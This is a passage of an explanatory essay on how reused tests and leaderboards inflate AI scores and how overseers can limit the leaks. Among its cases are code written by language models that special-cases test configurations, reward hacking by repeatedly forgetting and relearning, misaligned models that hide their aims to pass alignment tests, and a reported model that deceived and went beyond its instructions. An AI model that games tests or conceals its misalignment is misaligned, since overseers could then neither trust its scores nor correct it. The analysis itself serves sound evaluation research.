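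Xu and Raginsky also derive a guarantee that holds with high probability, but it requires far more test items than the transcript bound. For 250 bits, it takes about 77,000 items to be 95% sure that the measured score is within 30 points of the true one, while the transcript bound takes about 1,000. Counting transcripts is therefore the better way to certify one particular model, but the mutual information is usually more informative about how much a whole practice inflates scores.

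Dwork and colleagues introduced a third measure, *max-information*, for cases where an average isn't good enough. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any result can raise the probability of any particular dataset. If the max-information is k bits, an event that had probability p before the developer saw anything has probability at most 2ᵏ·p afterwards. Short transcripts have low max-information, apart from a small chance of failure, and max-information adds up over adaptive steps.

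### How many questions any overseer can answer

An overseer could try to keep scores accurate by reporting something other than the plain average. In the simplified version that theorists study, an analyst repeatedly asks what share of the population has some property, such as being answered correctly by a given model. The overseer has n random samples from the population and must answer each question to within a small fixed error.

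If the analyst fixes the questions in advance, plain averages over n samples can accurately answer a number of questions almost exponential in n. If the questions are adaptive, meaning they can depend on earlier answers, plain averages can fail after about n questions. Dwork and colleagues prove that adding independent random noise to each answer raises this limit to about n². They also give a method that can answer almost exponentially many adaptive questions, but its running time is exponential in the number of features that describe each sample.

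No efficient method can accurately answer exponentially many adaptive questions about one test set, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography assumes they exist. Under this assumption, Hardt and Ullman (2014) prove in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that no efficient method can stay accurate for more than roughly n³ adaptive questions, where n is the number of examples in the test set. Steinke and Ullman (2014) lower this limit to about n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, which matches what adding noise to the answers achieves, apart from constants and logarithms.

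In both proofs, the analyst uses the answers to work out which samples the overseer holds. Hardt and Ullman's analyst identifies them one at a time with a *fingerprinting code*, a way to trace pirated films. A film company can put different hidden marks in each customer's copy, so that even if several customers mix their copies, the marks in the result identify at least one of them. Here the overseer's samples correspond to the customers, and the overseer's answers correspond to the pirated film.

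The analyst can identify one sample with about n² questions, then leave it out of all later questions and start again. After almost n rounds, or about n³ questions, only a few samples are still unknown, and the analyst can easily find a question that the overseer will get badly wrong. Encryption prevents the overseer from using the questions themselves to learn about the population. Steinke and Ullman's interactive code recovers all the samples with about n² questions in total, because it adjusts its marks as it identifies each sample.

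The results hold only for data with many features, because with few features the samples could cover every possible case. Steinke and Ullman prove that if each sample has around n² yes-or-no features, even an overseer with n samples and unlimited computing power can't stay accurate for more than about n² questions.

For a test of 1,000 items, n² is a million, but the theorems leave out constants, so the real threshold could be far from that. They also assume the worst possible analyst, who already knows the population's true distribution. A developer with that knowledge could calculate a model's true score without asking anyone. The theorems are therefore a reason for an overseer not to promise accuracy to everybody, but they don't predict how much an ordinary developer will inflate a score.

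### Attacks that use only comparisons

Many automated systems improve a program by repeatedly asking a language model for a new version and keeping it only if it beats the current best. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) applies the theory to such a loop. The test runs every version on the same N configurations (combinations of settings and input data), and each comparison supplies one bit of information. The paper proves an upper bound on score inflation and describes an attack that reaches this bound up to a constant factor.

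The upper bound is the transcript bound multiplied by B, the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. For ten rounds with one bit each and 95% confidence, certifying the final score to within a tenth of this range requires about 530 configurations. If every round returns three numbers at full computer precision (64 bits each), the transcript has 1,920 bits and the requirement rises to about 67,000. The test suites in Gallego's experiments used three configurations per task, which makes the bound 1.33 times the whole range for one-bit feedback and 14.9 times for full numerical feedback. A bound wider than the range certifies nothing about the final score.

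The figure of 67,000 depends on each round returning only three numbers, however many configurations the test has. If the test reported a separate number for each configuration, every extra configuration would add 640 bits to the transcript over the ten rounds, so the bound would stay at about 14.9 times the range no matter how large the test became. Rounding each of the three numbers to ten bits, or about a tenth of a percent of the range, would cut the requirement from 67,000 configurations to about 10,600.

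The attack needs programs that can identify which test case they are running on. A program that does cryptographic arithmetic, for example, can read the modulus from its input and run different code when it is 3329. Suppose programs can sort test cases into m equally common groups and raise or lower their score by σ in any of them.

The attacker pairs the groups. For each pair, they submit a program that does better by σ in one group and worse by σ in the other, and ask whether it beats a neutral reference program. From the answer, the attacker learns which of the two groups has more cases in the test. After m/2 comparisons, the attacker writes a final program that does well in the group with more test cases in each pair and badly in the other.

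In the population both groups of a pair are equally common, so the gains and losses cancel out, and the final program is truly no better than the reference. On the test, Gallego proves that its score is higher by at least

(σ/8) · √(m/N)

on average, as long as m is no more than a quarter of N. In simulations the gain was about 4.4 times this minimum. With 1,000 test cases, 250 groups and σ equal to half the range, 125 comparisons gained about 14% of the range. The transcript bound for 125 bits is 21%, and the majority vote would gain about 11 points from the same number of bits. An overseer who reveals nothing except which of two programs did better is therefore still exposed to most of the inflation that the bound allows.

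Making test cases unpredictable by varying them along a scale with many values, such as input size, protects only against programs that look for exact values. Gallego proves that if no value has a probability above μ and a program names at most L of them, the average inflation is at most 2σL·√(μ/N). With 2,048 test cases, 128 named values and around 100,000 equally likely sizes, this bound is 0.018σ. If there were only 128 sizes, the paired attack would gain about 0.14σ. But a program can also sort sizes into ranges, and if the ranges are equally common, the attack works about as well as before.

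Neither theorem exactly describes Gallego's own test suites. Their three configurations are fixed, not randomly sampled, and three is too few for the theorem about the attack. Gallego argues that each departure from the model makes inflation easier, because a program can recognise three fixed cases perfectly. That seems right, but it means the numbers show only that three configurations can't certify a score. Evidence of how much inflation took place has to come from his experiments, where language models wrote code for specific test cases without being asked to.

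### Tests that measure the wrong thing

All of these bounds compare a score on the sampled items with the score on fresh items from the same population, marked by the same rule. They don't measure whether the rule or the population was well chosen. A citation grader that never opens the sources would accept invented citations on both the test questions and fresh ones, so its scores could be similar on both and still be a poor guide to quality.

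The missing property is usually called *construct validity*, meaning that a test measures the ability it claims to measure. It matters more as more depends on the scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) observes that the case for a new machine-learning method now rests largely on beating the previous best result on a benchmark. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists narrow research objectives among critics' complaints about fixed tests, and separately mentions the many reasons why benchmark results don't transfer to the real world.

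More items and less feedback reduce overfitting to the sample, but they don't fix a bad scoring rule. They can even make matters worse by giving a precise, well-certified score to a model that has learned to exploit the rule. Someone has to open the sources to find out whether the citations are real.

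## Ways to reveal less while still selecting

An overseer can keep scoring and selecting without giving a full answer every time. It can withhold answers that an honest developer hardly needs and blur the ones it gives. These methods usually require a larger test or make the scores less precise, and they can leave developers unsure what went wrong.

### Answering from the training data

The reusable holdout, an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, lets developers do whatever they like with the training data, but they can reach the holdout set only by asking the overseer for a model's average score. For each request, the overseer does the following:

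1. It computes the model's average score on the training data and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as four points plus a little random noise, it reports the training score.
3. Otherwise, it reports the holdout score with noise added and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

If a model does equally well on the training and holdout sets, its developer gets back the training score, which they already had, and learns that the two sets agree. The developer gets a score based on the holdout items only if the model overfits the training data, and the budget limits how often that happens.

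The noise makes the answers *differentially private*, which means that replacing any single holdout item would make no set of answers more than e^ε times as likely, with more noise giving a smaller ε. Researchers devised this condition to protect people whose records are in a database, but it also limits overfitting. If we swapped one test item for another before the developer started work, the original item would be new to the final model, and differential privacy implies that the model's expected score on it would be at most e^ε times lower. Averaging over all items, the expected test score is at most e^ε times the expected true score. With ε = 0.05, models with an average true score of 60% would average at most 63.1% on the test.

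In theory, the number of requests can grow almost exponentially with the number of holdout items n, as long as the developer overfits fewer than about n² times. But the theorem's constants are large. If the developer is allowed to overfit ten times, answering 1,000 requests to within ten points with 95% confidence would take about 17 million holdout items. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theorem's values for direct use, and their own experiment used much less noise than the theorem specifies.

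In that experiment, an analyst tried to predict random labels from 10,000 unrelated attributes. The analyst picked 500 attributes that correlated with the labels in both the training and the holdout data. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on an ordinary holdout set of 10,000 examples, although its true accuracy was 50%. With a threshold of four points, the reusable holdout prevented this overfitting, although its reported accuracy could still be off by up to four points. When 20 of the attributes had a weak but real link to the labels, the analyst still found a good classifier.

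Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler method, SparseValidate, which reports to the developer only whether the two scores agree and stops after a set number of disagreements. Few transcripts are possible, so the transcript bound applies. With a five-point threshold, the case that took 17 million items takes about 12,400. But a developer who has overfitted doesn't find out the correct score.

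### Reporting only clear improvements

The Ladder, the leaderboard that Blum and Hardt designed, compares each submission with the same team's best published score. If the new score beats it by more than a fixed margin, the overseer publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise, the overseer repeats the old score.

Suppose the margin is five points and scores start at 50%. The published score can then rise at most ten times, however many models the team submits. After 250 submissions on 1,000 items, counting the possible transcripts limits score inflation to 15 points with 95% confidence, compared with 93 points for exact scores. In general, Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the published best score is at most proportional to

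(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

for k submissions and n items. No leaderboard can guarantee an error below roughly √(log k/n), even if the team fixes all its submissions in advance.

The Ladder leaves most questions unanswered and guarantees only that the published score is close to the true score of the team's best submission so far. Its guarantee is therefore consistent with the proofs that no efficient overseer can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive questions.

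Coarse rounding alone also blocks the majority-vote attack. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a random answer sheet almost always scores between 45% and 55%. If the overseer rounds scores to the nearest ten points, nearly every sheet gets a reported score of 50%, so the attacker can't tell which sheets did better.

But rounding still leaks information near the boundaries. Suppose an attacker has a model that scores 60%. They can spoil its answers one at a time until the sheet scores just below 55%, where one more correct answer would raise the published score from 50% to 60%. Changing any one answer on that sheet then reveals whether the new answer is right. With the Ladder, this trick works only once per boundary, because the published score can't fall back to 50%.

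The Ladder's margin has to be fixed. Blum and Hardt also proposed a version without a fixed margin, in which a submission only has to pass a rough significance test against the previous best. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, showed how to exploit it. The attacker takes the best sheet so far and changes one "yes" to "no" and one "no" to "yes". If both new answers are right, the score rises by 2/n. Because the two sheets differ on only two questions, the test requires a rise of only about 1.4/n, so the overseer publishes the new score.

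Extra accounts also weaken the Ladder. Zheng proves an error bound that grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, and someone who opens a new account for every submission gets the same feedback as an ordinary leaderboard would give. Publishing exact ranks instead of scores doesn't help. An attacker with two accounts can copy the answers from the higher-ranked one, change one answer and submit the result from the other. If that account then ranks higher, the change was right.

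The main drawback of the Ladder is that it doesn't report small improvements. With a five-point margin, a team that makes a real gain of two points won't hear about it. Finer margins require many more items. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Zheng calculates that a precision of ten points takes 1,000 items and a precision of one point takes a million.

In practice, the loss may be modest. Blum and Hardt used the version of the Ladder without a set margin to rescore 1,785 submissions to a machine-learning competition on the website Kaggle. Only a few of the top ten places changed, and the differences between the two leaderboards were not statistically significant. The competition had seen little overfitting, so the result doesn't show how well the Ladder prevents it.

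*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* went further and withheld the scores. In its experiments, research agents running on Anthropic's Claude could submit up to 50 models and learned only whether each one beat the best so far. With 5,000 test items and at most seven improvements, the first model's measured accuracy is guaranteed to be within 2.4 points of its true accuracy, and the seventh's within 4.7. Across eight datasets, these agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. But they had plenty of training data in which to look for faults, so a developer without similar data might need the scores more.

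### Fresh items and random subsamples

Completely fresh items remove the problem, since nobody has had a chance to adapt to them. But testing 250 models on 100 fresh items each takes 25,000 items. Items can also be hard to keep fresh while they are in use. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that testing a proprietary model through its developer's interface shows the developer the questions in plain text. It proposes sending the model's weights and the questions, both encrypted, to a sealed area of a processor.

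A cheaper option is to score each model on a random subsample of one fixed test. Blanc (2023), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, proves that the randomness of the subsample is protection enough if each answer has few possible values, and that no further noise is necessary. If each request uses w of the n items and has r possible answers, all the answers together reveal at most

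4 · (sum of w(r − 1) over all requests) / n

nats about the test items.

Suppose an overseer scores 250 models, each on 100 random draws from a 1,000-item test. Each draw counts as a request with w = 1 and r = 2, so the bound is 100 nats, or 144 bits, compared with up to 2,500 bits for exact scores on the full test. Average inflation is then at most 22 points, but each score now has a standard error of up to five points. Subsampling becomes more attractive as the number of models grows, because a reused test only has to double in size when the number of models quadruples, while the number of fresh items needed would quadruple too. Blanc notes that earlier impossibility results rule out anything better than this square-root growth.

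### A sealed audit with signed rewards

Some training schemes reward an agent whenever its score on a test improves. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, examine when such rewards reflect real progress. The agent can't choose, alter or inspect the test, which they call a sealed audit, and sees only the scores the overseer releases. Let L₀ be the model's initial loss on the audit (its prediction error, so lower is better) and L₁, L₂ and so on its loss after each round. If the reward for each round is the drop in loss, the total after T rounds is

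(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + … + (L_T₋₁ − L_T) = L₀ − L_T.

All the intermediate losses cancel. When an agent gets worse, the reward it gained by improving is subtracted, so it can't gain by repeatedly getting worse and improving again.

This works only if the reward can be negative. If the overseer rewards improvements and ignores declines, an agent can earn unlimited reward by repeatedly forgetting something and relearning it. In one test of this cycle, the one-sided rewards added up to 1.42 although the model ended slightly worse than it began. The audit also has to stay the same. When Mittal and Gupta scored an agent on its own stream of training data instead, its apparent progress was about 40 times its progress on the audit.

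A real audit has a limited number of items, so its measured loss can differ from the true loss. If the difference is never more than Δ for any model the agent could reach, the total measured improvement exceeds the true improvement by at most 2Δ, however many rounds there are, because the total depends only on the first and last losses. Keeping Δ small is hard, because a model that can memorise the audit items can have a low measured loss and a high true one. After training directly on a 24-item audit, one model appeared to improve by 2.39 when it had got worse by 1.50.

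Mittal and Gupta also tested an attacker that saw only released scores. It made 8,000 queries about a 200-item audit, in 20 separate runs for each way of releasing scores. The gap in this table is the improvement on the reused items minus the improvement on fresh ones:

| How the overseer releases scores | Average gap | Runs above the 1.64 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Full score on the same items | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
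| Score on a fresh random subsample | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| Ladder | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| Rounded score | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| One release only | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

The threshold of 1.64 is the value of 2Δ that Hoeffding's inequality gives for 8,000 models fixed in advance. Plain reuse produced a gap twice that size because the attacker adapted its models to the scores. Subsampling weakened the attack but did not stop it, leaving a gap that was below the threshold but still 42% as large as under plain reuse.

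The zeros are encouraging, but an overseer that never released a score would get zeros too. To choose among these methods, we would also need to know how much real progress each one hides. The attack depended on the audit being small. It beat the threshold in every run with up to 800 items and in none with 3,200 or more, and it stayed below the threshold in a full-scale version of the experiment.

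### Noise in best-of-n

Differential privacy can also protect a reward model's training data, which consists of people's choices between answers. Someone who can query a best-of-n service may be able to work out whether a particular choice was in that data. They would write prompts that tend to produce the two answers, then count how often each one is selected.

In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) limit what each selection reveals about any one person's data by adding random noise to each candidate's score before picking the highest. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the right. With noise of scale σ, a candidate with score r wins with probability proportional to e^(r/σ). If changing one person's data can shift any score by at most s, it can change this probability by a factor of at most e^(2s/σ). Setting σ = 2s/ε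 therefore makes each selection differentially private with a privacy budget of ε.

The same noise acts as KL regularisation. As the number of candidates grows, the output distribution approaches the one that maximises

average score − σ · KL divergence from the reference policy.

More noise keeps the outputs closer to the reference policy, which also limits reward hacking. Jain and colleagues point out that their algorithm is soft best-of-n with the softness set by the privacy budget.

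Their bound on regret, the measure that Huang and colleagues used, is roughly

σC + E²/σ + E√C,

where E is the reward model's typical error and a high C again means poor coverage. Too much noise wastes the reward model's information, and too little lets errors decide the winner. The best compromise is σ = E/√C.

In their example, E is 0.35, C is 2 and s is 0.1. The best noise scale for reward is then 0.35/√2 ≈ 0.25, while privacy requires at least 0.2/ε. The two are equal when ε is about 0.8. For any larger budget, the noise that is best for reward already provides enough privacy. An overseer with a budget of 8 should still keep the noise at 0.25, because cutting it to the minimum of 0.025 would make the error term ten times larger.

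The example has practical limits. The regret bound is about 1.5, so it is informative only if rewards span a wider range. On a five-point scale, the theorem would require more than two billion candidates per prompt. It also assumes normally distributed errors. In practice nobody knows C, so an overseer can't check whether it is above or below the threshold. Jain and colleagues therefore propose a second algorithm that sets the amounts of regularisation and privacy noise separately.

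In experiments with 4,096 candidates from Phi-3-Mini, noise helped most when the reward model was poor. With the weakest reward model, ordinary best-of-n lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.2%, while the noisy version raised it by 0.3%. With the strongest reward model, noise cut the gain on MMLU from 8.4% to 3.4%. The 12.7% drop in MMLU accuracy under ordinary best-of-n with the Llama reward model is hard to interpret, because Huang and colleagues had reported a 25.4% gain in a similar set-up.

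All of this protects individual preference records but does not hide the general criteria. If thousands of people preferred answers with citations, removing one person's record would barely change the reward model, and its winners would still show the preference. Suppose the citation grader gives one point for a citation and adds noise of scale 0.25. About 92% of its winners will cite a source, compared with 99% without noise and 25% of the policy's ordinary answers. The first winner still gives an observer 0.38 bits of information about the preference, down from 0.51 without noise.

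Even the protection of individual records weakens with each answer, because each one uses up part of the privacy budget. Jain and colleagues' second algorithm uses less of the budget when it accepts an answer early, which let it answer about three times as many queries in one test. But the total budget in that test was 50, which is too large to protect anyone because it allows one record to make an output up to e⁵⁰ times as likely.

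### Drawing the tasks at random

Hiding or replacing test items doesn't help much if every new item is of the same kind. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) describes an automatically evolved program for ALFWorld, a set of text-based household games. It won 93.3% of the held-out games without using a language model, because those games had the same objects and rules as the ones it had evolved on.

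*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of tasks as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants models that do well on every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. The developer may know of others and wants a high score. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer does best by training for exactly those. The paper proves that no fixed, published set can guarantee the best outcome for society when the evaluator doesn't know all the tasks.

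If the evaluator draws one task at random from a private set after the developer has finished the model, the developer does best by maximising the average score over all the tasks that might come up, weighted by how likely each one seems. If the developer thinks the evaluator might test for safety faults in Swahili, it has a reason to fix them, even if the evaluator has never thought of such a test. But secrecy gives the developer no reason to work on something it is sure nobody will test.

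Truong and colleagues define misalignment as how far the developer's model falls short of the best one for society. They show that it is at most 4B times the total variation distance between the developer's expectations and the tasks' real importance, where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on one task. Since the shortfall can't exceed B, the bound is informative only if the distance is below a quarter.

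Repeated testing gives the private set away. Each round shows the developer which tasks came up, so its expectations move towards the evaluator's actual habits. If there are |F| tasks in total and the developer has observed m draws, the bound on misalignment is

4B · m/(m + |F|).

With 400 tasks, this bound is about 0.1B after ten observations and 0.36B after 40. From 134 observations on, it exceeds B and no longer guarantees anything. An evaluator that reveals one task per round reaches that point in 134 rounds, and one that reveals 16 per round reaches it in nine. But a score based on a single task is very noisy, and averaging over k tasks cuts the variance by a factor of about k.

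The formula generously assumes that the developer starts with accurate expectations and gives them as much weight as |F| observations. Truong and colleagues' prior has a total weight of only one. With that prior, the fraction would be m/(m + 1), and the guarantee would disappear after a single observed task. The direction of the effect seems right, but the rate depends on how firmly developers hold their initial beliefs, which nobody has measured.

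Drawing fresh tasks from the same distribution doesn't solve this, because the developer learns the distribution itself. The evaluator has to keep adding kinds of task that the test is missing, which it can find by reading incident reports or checking which languages and skills the test covers. If a share ρ of the test changes each round, old observations go out of date after about 1/ρ rounds, so the developer's useful knowledge stops growing.

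Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds using 48 models' results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The evaluator initially tested only four of eight underlying skills. Without correction, misalignment kept growing, but when the evaluator shifted 10% or 20% of the test towards missing skills each round, it peaked and then fell. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated the test slowly, as many public benchmarks do. HELM, a collection of language-model tests from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

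### What honest developers need to see

If the overseer reports only that a model failed, the developer won't know whether it invented a source or misread the question, so they won't know what to fix. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues that closed benchmarks likewise make it harder to tell why a score changed. It adds that secrecy doesn't stop developers from testing many versions privately and publishing only the best results.

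A common compromise is to keep two sets of cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent system in which the agents see every detail of their failures on the training cases but nothing from the held-out cases. The test reports only a pass rate for the held-out cases, which the system uses to watch for overfitting, not as a target.

This takes more cases than many teams have. On the system's largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 on 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain amounts to only two cases, though *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* treats the match as good evidence that the improvement was general. Its other held-out sets had four to eight cases, so a single case changed the pass rate by 12 to 25 points.

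If the held-out cases cover faults that the training cases don't, the overseer may have to disclose some of those cases. It can then move them to the training set and write replacements. On a 1,000-item test, explaining 20 failures would use up 2% of the items, which is acceptable if replacements are easy to write. Losing even 2% may be too much for a safety test that takes experts months to write. Still, withholding a dangerous failure to protect the test would defeat the test's purpose, which is to get such failures fixed.

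Secrecy also hides the overseer's mistakes. If a grader never opens the sources that answers cite, outsiders who can't see its decisions are unlikely to notice. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) recommends keeping live items secret while publishing who runs the test, how they produce the items and choose the evaluators, and when they retire old items. A published procedure could also state whether graders open the sources. That would reveal something about the criteria to a policy's developers, but only that invented citations don't work.

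## Rejecting whole models with an alignment test

An overseer can keep a test out of training, run it once on the finished model, and discard the model if it fails. This is rejection sampling with models in place of answers. Machine-learning researchers would say the overseer is using the test for *validation* rather than training. The choice matters a great deal for tests of *alignment*, which are meant to show whether a model pursues what its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. A model that has only learned to pass such a test may be more dangerous than one that fails it.

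### Discarding a model or correcting it

Suppose developers have a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, but a randomly chosen idea produces one only 10% of the time. The developers also have a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. Of 100 models trained this way, ten are aligned and nine of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and nine of those pass too. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

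Suppose the developers instead train against the test by adding a penalty for failing it. Suppose also that a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would make it pass but leave it misaligned. Training will probably make that change. If every model ends up passing, passing is no evidence of alignment, and the chance that a model is aligned is back at 10%.

The 50% follows arithmetically from the set-up, while the 10% is a guess about how training behaves. A penalty might push some models into real alignment, and the assumptions don't determine how many. There is still good reason to expect penalizing and discarding to give different results, because a penalty changes the model that failed, while discarding it changes only which model the developers keep.

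The number of retries doesn't affect the 50%, as long as each draw is independent. The chance that the first pass comes on draw k and the model is aligned is

0.82ᵏ⁻¹ · 0.09,

and the chance that the first pass comes on draw k and the model is misaligned is exactly the same. A model that passes after 20 failures is as likely to be aligned as one that passes first time.

Retries do increase how often the developers release a misaligned model. If they train one model and release it only if it passes, they release a misaligned one 9% of the time and nothing 82% of the time. With up to ten runs, the figures are 43% and 14%. If they keep training models until one passes, they release a misaligned one half the time. The one-run policy is safer in large part because the developers usually release nothing.

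Rejection also changes which kind of misaligned model remains. If the misaligned models that pass are the ones that hide their aims well, their share rises from 9% of all models before the test to 50% of the models that pass it.

### When developers learn from the failures

Real developers don't draw the next idea blindly. They read what went wrong and change something. If the change makes misaligned models better at passing and does nothing else, the test loses its value:

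| Misaligned models that pass | All models that pass | Average runs until a pass | Passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 5.6 | 50% |
| 50% | 54% | 1.9 | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 1.1 | 10% |

In the last row, the developers never use the test in training, but the corrections they make by hand have the same result as training against it.

Moving down this table would feel like progress to the developers, because models pass sooner. Real progress could look the same. Suppose the developers learned from the failures how to align models, so that the aligned share rose from 10% to 55% while the test stayed as good as before. Then 54% of models would pass, as in the middle row, but 92% of those would be aligned instead of 17%.

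How much the developers can learn depends on what a failure report contains. A pass-or-fail verdict alone carries at most 0.68 bits on average when 18% of models pass. Since the developers stop at the first pass, ten attempts allow only 11 possible transcripts, or at most 3.5 bits. By the transcript bound, this leaves little room to fit the test's particular scenarios. Reports that give the result for each of 200 scenarios could total around 900 bits over the 4.6 failures that occur on average before a pass.

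Developers can respond to the same report in different ways. If it shows that the model lied about deleting a file, they could add training examples about deleted files, but this might only teach the model to be honest about deleted files. Or they could look for the part of training that rewarded lying and remove it.

### Objections to the simple calculation

The ideas on a real list tend to succeed or fail together, because they come from one research community and successive training runs may differ in only a few settings. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first pass comes on the second attempt, the chance falls to 10%, and on the third to about 1%, because each failure is evidence that none of the ideas work.

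A milder version may be more realistic. Suppose the share of ideas that work is equally likely to be 19% or 1%. A pass after five failures then gives a 38% chance of alignment, and a pass after ten gives 25%. So the number of retries matters unless the draws are independent.

The starting figures may also be far too favorable. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. Passing seven such tests would raise the chance to 56% if the tests' errors were independent. But a misaligned model that can tell when it is being tested could pass all seven for the same reason.

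A more basic objection is that training on a test isn't always worse than holding it back. Bayes' rule gives

odds of alignment after a pass = (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models) × odds before the test.

Training on the test usually makes the first factor smaller, but it may make the second larger. Suppose it raises the pass rate of misaligned models from 10% to 50% and the share of aligned models from 10% to 40%. A model that passes is then aligned 55% of the time, slightly more often than with rejection alone. If training raised the aligned share only to 36%, it would do no better than rejection alone.

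Such a gain is most plausible early in training. A weak model may have no settled values and no ability to fake them, so rewarding it for passing the test could shape the values it develops. Near the end of training, the same reward may only teach a capable model to conceal more of its values.

Even when developers hold back an alignment test for validation, the models they validate have probably been shaped by training on many things that resemble it. Ordinary training text includes conversations in which people ask an AI about its intentions, and ordinary graders favour answers that sound honest. A test therefore doesn't become trustworthy merely because developers label it "validation". But this doesn't justify training on any particular test. To know whether that would help, developers would have to measure how many more models are truly aligned, which would require a second test that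 they trusted more.

If a training run costs billions of dollars, a company may be willing to discard two or three models but not 20. With three runs, the developers in the example get a model that passes only 45% of the time. Otherwise they have to either release nothing or find reasons to release a model that failed.

Developers could instead use the test on cheap trial runs to decide which training methods to drop. Suppose one method in ten always produces aligned models and the others never do. If three models trained with the same method all pass, there is a 99% probability that the method is good, provided that the test's errors are independent from run to run. If a bad method tends to produce models that fool the test in the same way each time, three passes are little more evidence than one. Developers would still be learning from failures, but they would use them to choose between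 methods, not to repair a model that failed.

### Selecting again and again

Developers build each model partly from earlier ones, by reusing weights, data or training methods, so whatever gets past a test once can carry over to later models. The discussion so far has left this out by treating every model as built from scratch. Two groups of simple models of this process describe its possible effects.

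*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) treats an AI model as a set of "beliefs". Each belief has a signal, which determines how well it does on the alignment test, and a true value, which is its effect on the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative. Models that score well on the test leave more descendants.

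If signal and value are uncorrelated, deceptive beliefs rise from 25% of the initial pool to 35% of the final population. Selection removes beliefs that test badly, whether or not they are harmful, and half of the beliefs that test well are harmful. If signal and value are perfectly correlated, no deceptive beliefs remain. Selecting harder mostly sped up the change and made little difference to the final population.

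Another version draws beliefs from beneficial, neutral and deceptive clusters. With 10% of beliefs drawn from the deceptive cluster, 32% of beliefs in the final population were deceptive. The true starting share was probably above 10%, because a neutral belief with a slightly negative value can also count as deceptive. An increase is still unsurprising, since the beneficial and deceptive clusters have the same average signal and the test can't separate them.

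Eicher also let new models pick up random beliefs, as a stand-in for fine-tuning or new data. Under strong selection, this raised the final test score from 0.70 to 0.96, while the average true value stayed slightly below zero. Retargeting the test at common deceptive beliefs lowered true value by 0.06 on its own. Gradually improving the correlation between signal and value cut the deceptive share by about four percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining both changes with random new beliefs cut the deceptive share by nine points and raised true value by 0.12, with no significant change in test scores. The study compared single changes and the full combination with a baseline but didn't test pairs, so we can't tell which parts of the combination were necessary.

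These results rest on the strong assumptions that beliefs act independently, their effects add up, each keeps a largely fixed value, and all evaluators are alike. No simulated model tries to work out the test. Giving harmful beliefs good signals almost guarantees that they survive, so I would put more weight on the comparison between remedies than on the percentages.

The second pair of models comes from *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal. They examine the hypothesis that an aligned AI system will eventually become misaligned if developers keep modifying it and their measures of alignment are fixed and unreliable, even if they select for alignment at every step.

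The first simulation follows 10,000 agents that all start out aligned. Each agent has two traits: its probability of becoming misaligned at each step, and whether developers could detect that misalignment. Developers replace the misaligned agents they detect with aligned agents whose traits come from the current population. The aligned share falls only logarithmically with the number of steps, so it drops about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. The decline slows because developers first catch the agents that drift into misalignment quickly, which leaves a population that drifts slowly. If the starting population includes few slow drifters, undetectable misalignment has time to build up before the decline slows.

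The assumption that every replacement is aligned is optimistic. In a simpler case, 5% of aligned models turn misaligned in each generation, and a fixed test catches 90% of those and never catches the rest. If developers replace the discarded models with aligned ones, half the population is misaligned after about 140 generations. If they instead use copies of models that passed, this takes 47 generations, because they also copy the undetected misaligned models.

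The second simulation trains a single model against a detector, and training can change both the model's alignment and how much the detector overestimates it. Each time the detector reports a problem, training makes the model a little more aligned and the detector a little less reliable. Small random changes towards misalignment then accumulate undetected. False alarms alone are enough to make the detector less reliable. But if fooling the detector also makes the model less capable, the model can stay aligned. This set-up fits a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity better than it fits a test that outsiders run on finished models, because a discarded model gets no further training against the test.

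Clymer and colleagues themselves guess that the hypothesis is either wrong or describes an effect too slow to matter. When they trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on neutral instructions, it barely drifted. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, which the hypothesis doesn't predict.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17.

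This sequence fits several explanations. OpenAI may have found and removed the cause of the deception, trained a new model that happened to be better, or changed the model in ways that mainly improved its test results. Nothing in the sequence shows that the last one happened.

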